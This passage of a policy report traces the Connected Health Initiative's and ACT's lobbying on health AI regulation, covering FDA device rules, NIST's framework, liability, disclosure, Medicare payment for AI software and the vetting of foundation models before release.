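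Payment is unclear too. CHI wanted existing payment models to encourage the use of AI, but the 20-minute minimum in Medicare's main monitoring code discouraged it. If software cut a nurse's monthly work on a patient to 12 minutes, the practice could lose the fee.

### What CHI asked of the FDA

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper on machine-learning software that counts as a medical device. A company that substantially changes such software may need a new review. The FDA proposed letting a company describe its planned changes and how it would test them, then make those changes without a new review each time.

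The proposal drew on the FDA's Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert, which tested whether a company with proven quality practices could receive a lighter review of its products. CHI was among the groups that objected to the FDA's reliance on untested or unfinished ideas, as Mulero reported in *Industry Groups Question Aspects of CDRH’s AI/ML-Based SaMD Framework* (2019). The AMA and Microsoft also criticized the proposal.

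In February 2020 the Connected Health Initiative (2020), which still supported Pre-Cert, urged Stephen Hahn, the new FDA commissioner, to expand the pilot into a full program. It disclosed that its members were taking part in the pilot. It also asked Hahn for separate, risk-based guidance on AI and a responsible path to market for locked AI devices, and criticized the FDA's draft guidance on clinical decision support software for relying on a framework from an international forum of device regulators.

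CHI set out its technical case in a 2020 or 2021 paper by Sebastian Holst, with Reed and Scarpelli. They argued that a reviewer can learn what ordinary software will do by reading its code, but a machine-learning model's behavior depends on its training data, so regulators need quality controls for the data as well as the code. They also examined 127 public responses to the FDA's proposal. All supported updating the rules, but 64 percent answered none of the FDA's 18 questions.

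The paper called the FDA's exclusion of devices whose software keeps learning after release "a sound policy," but asked whether regulators might one day monitor each device separately, much as they license individual doctors. It added that if continuous learning had no compelling use, there was no need to solve the problem. This was a notable concession from an industry coalition, since some of its members might want to sell such products.

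Later policy matched some of what CHI wanted. In 2021 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts issued ten principles of good machine learning practice, as MHRA's *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices* (2024) recounts. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve plans for future changes to a device. But the FDA had proposed both ideas in 2019 and received more than 100 comments on them, so CHI probably deserves only a small share of the credit.

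The FDA ended the Pre-Cert pilot in September 2022 and concluded that a full program would need a new law. That month it also dropped the international framework from its guidance on decision software, as CHI might have wanted, but the final version brought more software under device rules than the draft had.

### The NIST comments of September 2022

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was meanwhile writing its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. On September 29, 2022, the Connected Health Initiative commented on the second draft. It supported the draft's voluntary status, its flexibility across industries, its use of international standards and its attention to harmful bias. Its main requests were:

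- a statement that the framework is not a baseline for judging conduct in lawsuits;
- regular updates, ideally every year;
- explicit design principles, with quality built in from the start;
- a clear call for developers to describe intended uses and risks truthfully and in plain terms;
- promotion of the framework abroad as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all mandates."

CHI also complained that other agencies were pursuing "improper and infeasible approaches to AI liability." Its example was an August 2022 HHS proposal to bar healthcare providers and insurers that receive federal money from discriminating through clinical algorithms. CHI did not explain its objection in the letter. It probably disliked holding doctors or hospitals responsible for flaws that only the developer could see, since it wanted responsibility assigned according to the ability to reduce risk. Still, CHI's own principles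 call for rules to keep biased data from harming patients, and HHS had proposed such a rule, with a clear duty and an enforcer.

NIST published the final framework on January 26, 2023. Like the draft, it is voluntary and flexible across industries. It kept most of what CHI had praised in the draft but included few of the additions CHI had requested. It covers human-centered design but doesn't set out the labeled design principles CHI wanted, and it contains no statement about lawsuits. NIST planned a formal review by 2028 but did not commit to yearly updates.

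## What CHI asks of government on health AI, 2023 to 2026

In early 2024, CHI published its Health AI Roles and Interdependency Framework, which addresses who should answer for an AI tool's mistakes. NIST's final framework had not settled that question.

### Who answers for a mistake

The framework describes what CHI calls the health AI value chain, meaning everyone involved from writing an algorithm to using it on a patient. It defines each actor and their part in keeping a tool safe and effective, and explains how the actors depend on one another. CHI circulated it among federal agencies and hoped that they and Congress would use it to draft liability policy, according to Inside Health Policy.

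For example, suppose a developer tests a tool for finding lung tumors only on scans from new machines, and a hospital uses it with old ones. A radiologist, reassured by the tool's "clear" result, reads a scan too quickly and misses a tumor. The developer knew which machines the test scans came from, the hospital knew which machines it owned, and the radiologist may have known neither. CHI had long held that responsibility should follow the ability to reduce risk. On that view, the developer would probably be responsible if it hid the limitation, and the hospital would probably be responsible if the developer disclosed the limitation and the hospital ignored it.

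That still doesn't determine how much each of them should pay an injured patient. In May 2024 the Connected Health Initiative (2024) told HHS's health IT office that everyone involved would "benefit from understanding the distribution of risk and liability," but did not propose a distribution.

The AMA, a CHI member, has been more specific. AMA's *Success in health care AI comes down to teamwork* divides duties among developers, deployers and end users, much as CHI does. But under AMA policy since 2019, companies that sell autonomous diagnostic software must also accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. Doctors have reason to want that made explicit, because the Federation of State Medical Boards advised in April 2024 that physicians remain responsible for the care they give with AI, even though they can rarely inspect the software.

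In May 2024, HHS adopted a version of the nondiscrimination rule that CHI had criticized to NIST. Since May 2025, providers and insurers that take federal money have had to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce discrimination by the tools they use in patient care. When HHS judges those efforts, it may consider what the developer told the provider or insurer. The software's user still bears the duty, but the final rule partly addresses the objection that a clinic can't fix problems it has no way to see.

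### What developers should disclose

CHI's paper *Advancing Transparency for Artificial Intelligence in the Healthcare Ecosystem* is meant to build trust in AI, mainly among care teams and patients. In a March 2024 statement of CHI's recommendations, ACT summarized the information to share as what a tool is intended for, how it was developed and how well it performs. A nurse could learn from this that a tool had never been tested on children, for instance, without seeing its code.

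CHI has been inconsistent about how much outsiders should be able to check algorithms. In its May 2024 letter, it returned to its principles' strict demand that algorithms be auditable and explainable, without the exceptions allowed in its 2021 transparency paper. But it also recommended that paper as a guide, so it is unclear which version CHI expects regulators to enforce for a model that nobody can fully explain.

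Two schemes from the same period set out disclosure in more detail. From January 2025, HHS required makers of certified health records to show users how the predictive tools they supply were trained and tested, including for fairness. CHAI designed a "model card," a short standard label that lists a tool's uses, data, test results and known risks. Because both schemes specify each item to disclose, a hospital can compare two products, which is hard under a general duty to be truthful.

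### Who should test the software

A label can only include results from tests that someone has run. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested the health record company Epic's program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. Hospitals across the country had installed it before anyone outside the company published a large test of it.

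An AI tool's performance can also change after installation. Duke-Margolis (2026), Duke University's health policy institute, lists this "performance drift" among the risks that AI adds to those of ordinary clinical tools. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, ranked AI first among health technology hazards for 2025. Hospitals therefore have reason to test a tool on their own patients, both before relying on it and at intervals afterward.

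CHAI's early proposal was a network of "assurance laboratories," which 24x7's *Coalition for Health AI Unveils Blueprint for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* describes as part of CHAI's planned technical guidance. Each laboratory would run a developer's tool on patient data the developer had never seen and report the results. These tests would catch some failures that a company's own tests miss, but a good result at one hospital might not hold at another. Laboratories also charge fees, which would be harder for a start-up to pay than for Microsoft.

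The plan drew political attacks, including a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, that accused the Biden administration of giving CHAI and its large technology backers the power to regulate their smaller rivals. That overstates CHAI's position, since it never had legal authority over anyone. But federal officials had worked closely with it, and companies that help write a standard can shape it to favor their own products.

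CHAI has since put more effort into how hospitals govern AI. In September 2025, it and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance on responsible use, the National Law Review reported. Fierce Healthcare's *Coalition for Health AI unveils governance playbooks for responsible AI adoption* says that CHAI's newer playbooks give hospitals a way to earn a voluntary certification that the Joint Commission planned to offer in 2026. This kind of certification assesses a hospital's procedures, so a well-run hospital could pass while using a poor algorithm, though it would be more likely than a badly run one to notice the problem.

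CHI does not appear to have answered CHAI's proposals publicly. In its May 2024 letter, CHI called for clinical validation, rigorous methods and prompt reports of harm, which is part of what the researchers want. But in that letter CHI expected developers to document their own methods and results, and it did not ask for independent testing.

### The requests of 2024

CHI's March 2024 statement was addressed mainly to Congress. Apart from transparency and payment, it asked the government to:

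- adopt common terms for medical AI, and use CHI's account of the value chain as a baseline;
- build on NIST's voluntary framework, with duties that grow with a tool's intended use and known harms;
- remove barriers to AI in MIPS and in alternative payment models.

CHI pointed to a classification in the AMA's CPT code set for terminology. Under it, software is "assistive" if it only detects something, "augmentative" if it measures or analyzes data for a clinician, and "autonomous" if it reaches a conclusion by itself. The category affects payment because Medicare's fee for a service normally includes a doctor's work, and an autonomous tool may involve none.

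In its May letter, CHI responded to a draft federal plan for health information technology through 2030. It asked the government to add a goal devoted to "responsibly developing and scaling up AI tools" or, failing that, to make AI a priority within the existing goals. The final plan, published that September, discussed AI but kept the draft's four goals.

Other requests in the letter concerned the data that AI needs. CHI complained that many health record systems let outside apps read data but not write it back. A monitoring app may therefore be able to read a patient's diagnosis but not add that morning's blood pressure to the record. CHI also wanted clinicians to earn MIPS credit for using technology outside the government's certification program. It wrote that automation would help with prior authorization, the process by which insurers approve care in advance, but that insurers also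 needed to require fewer approvals, since a faster process does not help a patient whose new plan refuses a long-standing medication.

The evidence for AI's benefits was the weakest part of the letter. CHI cited estimates from 2017 publications that AI could improve health outcomes by 30 to 40 percent and save $150 billion a year by 2026. Its figure for administrative costs, 31 percent of health spending, came from a 2003 study of 1999 data, though CHI presented it as current. AI may still save money, but the savings estimate was a forecast by Accenture, a consulting firm that sells AI services. Measured savings would have been much better evidence, and by 2024 CHI could have looked for them.

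### Why Medicare struggles to pay for AI

Medicare bases a doctor's fee partly on the costs of running a practice. Direct expenses are the staff time, supplies and equipment used to treat a particular patient. Indirect expenses are overhead, such as rent and office computers, which CMS spreads across services by formula. CMS has usually treated software as overhead, and much of it has no billing code of its own.

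Suppose a practice pays a software company $50 to analyze each of 100 heart scans a year. If CMS counts the $50 as a direct expense, it raises the fee for each scan, though probably by less than $50 because CMS scales these costs down to fit its budget. If CMS counts the software as overhead and the scan's fee stays the same, the practice spends $5,000 a year and Medicare pays it nothing extra. The practice has a financial reason not to buy the software, even if the analysis would spare some patients an invasive test.

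In March 2024 CHI asked CMS to treat AI software that counts as a medical device as a direct expense. That would leave out scheduling programs and most software that drafts doctors' notes, which resemble overhead. It would also link payment to the FDA's rules, so a developer who accepted device regulation would have a better chance of being paid.

Direct payment has its own problems. Unlike making another bandage, running an algorithm once more costs very little, so the seller's price mostly reflects what it thinks buyers will pay. If Medicare accepts that price, sellers can raise it, and a fee for every use rewards use whether or not patients benefit. The Physician Fee Schedule also has a fixed budget in most circumstances, so higher payments for software mean lower payments for other services. CHI's software companies and some of its doctors therefore have conflicting interests, and the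 March statement did not say where the money should come from.

CMS has improvised how it pays for individual products. For software that detects diabetic eye disease, it first let regional contractors set the price and later used values from another eye service. In *CMS signals intent to revamp how it pays for clinical software and AI*, Palmer (2026) observes that the agency is good at pricing a cotton swab or the wear on a CT scanner, but has trouble pricing an algorithm that predicts heart risk from a scan.

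### The 2027 proposals

In July 2026 CMS proposed a category called "Software as a Medical Service," or SaMS. Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* describes it as clinical software that analyzes patient data and produces a diagnosis, risk score or treatment recommendation. According to ATA Action, the proposed fee schedule used the same category but excluded remote monitoring and prescription digital therapeutics, which are apps that deliver treatment. Software that reanalyzes laboratory data would move from the laboratory fee schedule to the physician fee schedule.

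The clearest changes were for hospital outpatient departments, where Medicare groups services with similar costs and pays one rate for each group. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog on Medicare policy, reports that CMS proposed to put 36 billing codes in the new category. CMS would move 21 of them from the ordinary groups to groups for new technology, at close to their 2026 rates. A new label, "O1," would mark the software for separate payment. The blog called the plan a "holding pen" because CMS had not yet chosen a permanent method.

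The proposal came close to CHI's wish for Medicare to recognize medical software as a cost in itself. But keeping rates near their 2026 level would not bring hospitals much new money for these 21 codes, and paying separately for software in hospitals does not make it a direct expense in a doctor's office, which CHI specifically requested. CMS also asked for ideas on paying for technology in primary care, including through fixed payments per patient. Under a fixed payment, a practice keeps what it saves, so CMS would not need to price each algorithm. But the practice would also have a reason to choose cheap software over good software unless Medicare measured the results.

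In November CMS presented the final fee schedule as a rule about prevention, primary care and duplicate billing. It is unclear whether the final rule kept the software category as proposed. The rule will end the traditional version of MIPS in 2031, so CHI's requests about MIPS credit will no longer apply then unless CMS carries them into the replacement.

### CHI's missing comments

CHI's view of these proposals is unknown. Searches found no CHI comments on the AI parts of the 2027 fee schedule or on the FDA's 2026 discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI, which writes text or creates images. CHI has filed comments on earlier fee schedules.

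Searches also found no CHI letter responding to a broader consultation. In December 2025 HHS (2025) asked what it could do to speed up the use of AI in clinical care, with replies due by February 23, 2026. According to GovCIO Media's *HHS Identifies Three Priorities for Clinical AI Adoption*, more than 7,000 comments arrived. A CHI letter could easily be among them, so not finding one is weak evidence that CHI did not comment.

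CHI made recommendations to the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that President Trump created in January 2025. CHI lists them among its publications, but the title does not indicate whether they concern AI.

### ACT's objection to vetting AI models

ACT was more vocal than CHI in 2026. It told its members that it was asking governments for AI rules that are "risk-based and scalable" and that account for context and intended use. In May it applied that position to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other companies build products.

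On May 4 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering ways to examine new models before their release. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) describes one option that would have put intelligence and cybersecurity officials in charge, though they would not necessarily have been able to block a model. Reed objected the same day in ACT's *The New York Times Reporting of the White House’s Interest Raises Red* (2026), arguing that FDA review suits AI applications sold as medical devices but is "unworkable" for the underlying models, and would add cost and delay for everyone who builds on them. Reed preferred to rely on existing law, such as the Federal Trade Commission's power to punish unfair or deceptive practices.

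The White House then issued an executive order that made its review voluntary. ACT welcomed that but warned that a voluntary review could become compulsory in practice, for example if federal buyers came to expect it. It also asked for one federal framework in place of potentially 50 sets of state rules. ACT spoke for small companies, but large ones would benefit too, including Apple, which is ACT's biggest known sponsor and develops its own foundation models.

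Reed's distinction is consistent with CHI's position on health AI. The FDA judges a device against its intended use, and a general model has no single use to test. A reviewer can check whether an app finds diabetic eye disease, but has no comparable way to check whether a general model works. The FDA's process is often less demanding than Reed's comparison with "critical lifesaving medical devices" implies. The agency had authorized more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices by July 2025, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), and it cleared most of them by comparing them with products already on the market.

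The distinction is harder to maintain when a medical app depends on another company's model. A start-up that rents a foundation model may never see the training data, and the model's developer can release an update that changes the app's answers. CHI called for quality controls on training data in its own technical paper. The FDA would therefore need information from the model's developer to review the app. CHI recognizes such dependence in principle in its framework, but Reed did not say in the statement who should have to supply the information.

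There is also a gap between the two layers. Someone who asks a general chatbot about chest pain is not using an app sold as a medical device, so the FDA may never have reviewed the chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission can punish a company for deceiving its customers, but usually after the harm has occurred. The White House was mainly worried about security, and testing a medical app would not show whether its underlying model could help criminals break into a hospital's network. ACT accepted that such risks are real and said the government should address them at "the right layer," but did not specify which layer it meant.

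### Federal decisions that match

Several federal actions in 2025 and 2026 resemble what CHI or ACT had requested, but that does not show that either group caused them. The administration had its own reasons for wanting faster adoption of AI. Thomas Keane, the national coordinator for health IT, said at a June event that Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had directed HHS to take an "AI-forward approach" (transcript in HHS 2026).

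| Request | Federal action | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| A national health AI strategy (CHI) | HHS published an AI strategy in December 2025 | Partly; much of it concerns HHS's own use of AI |
| Risk-based oversight of decision software (CHI) | The FDA loosened its guidance in January 2026 | Partly; more software escapes review, but risk is not the only test |
| Support for technology in value-based care (CHI) | A Medicare trial called ACCESS began in July 2026 and ties payment for some chronic care to results | Closely, for the conditions it covers |
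| Payment for AI software as a direct expense (CHI) | CMS proposed the SaMS category in July 2026 | Partly; it recognizes the software but sets no permanent method |
| No mandatory review of foundation models (ACT) | The 2026 executive order made review voluntary | Closely |
| More transparency about AI tools (CHI) | HHS proposed in December 2025 to drop its disclosure rule for AI in certified health records | It goes the other way |

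The HHS proposal, the last of these actions, would advance one of CHI's aims but hinder another. CHI complained in May 2024 of "over regulation" of certified health records, and the proposal would give their makers fewer rules to follow. But it would also remove the main federal requirement that hospitals and doctors be able to see how the predictive tools in those records were trained and tested. In its transparency paper, CHI sought to give them similar information.
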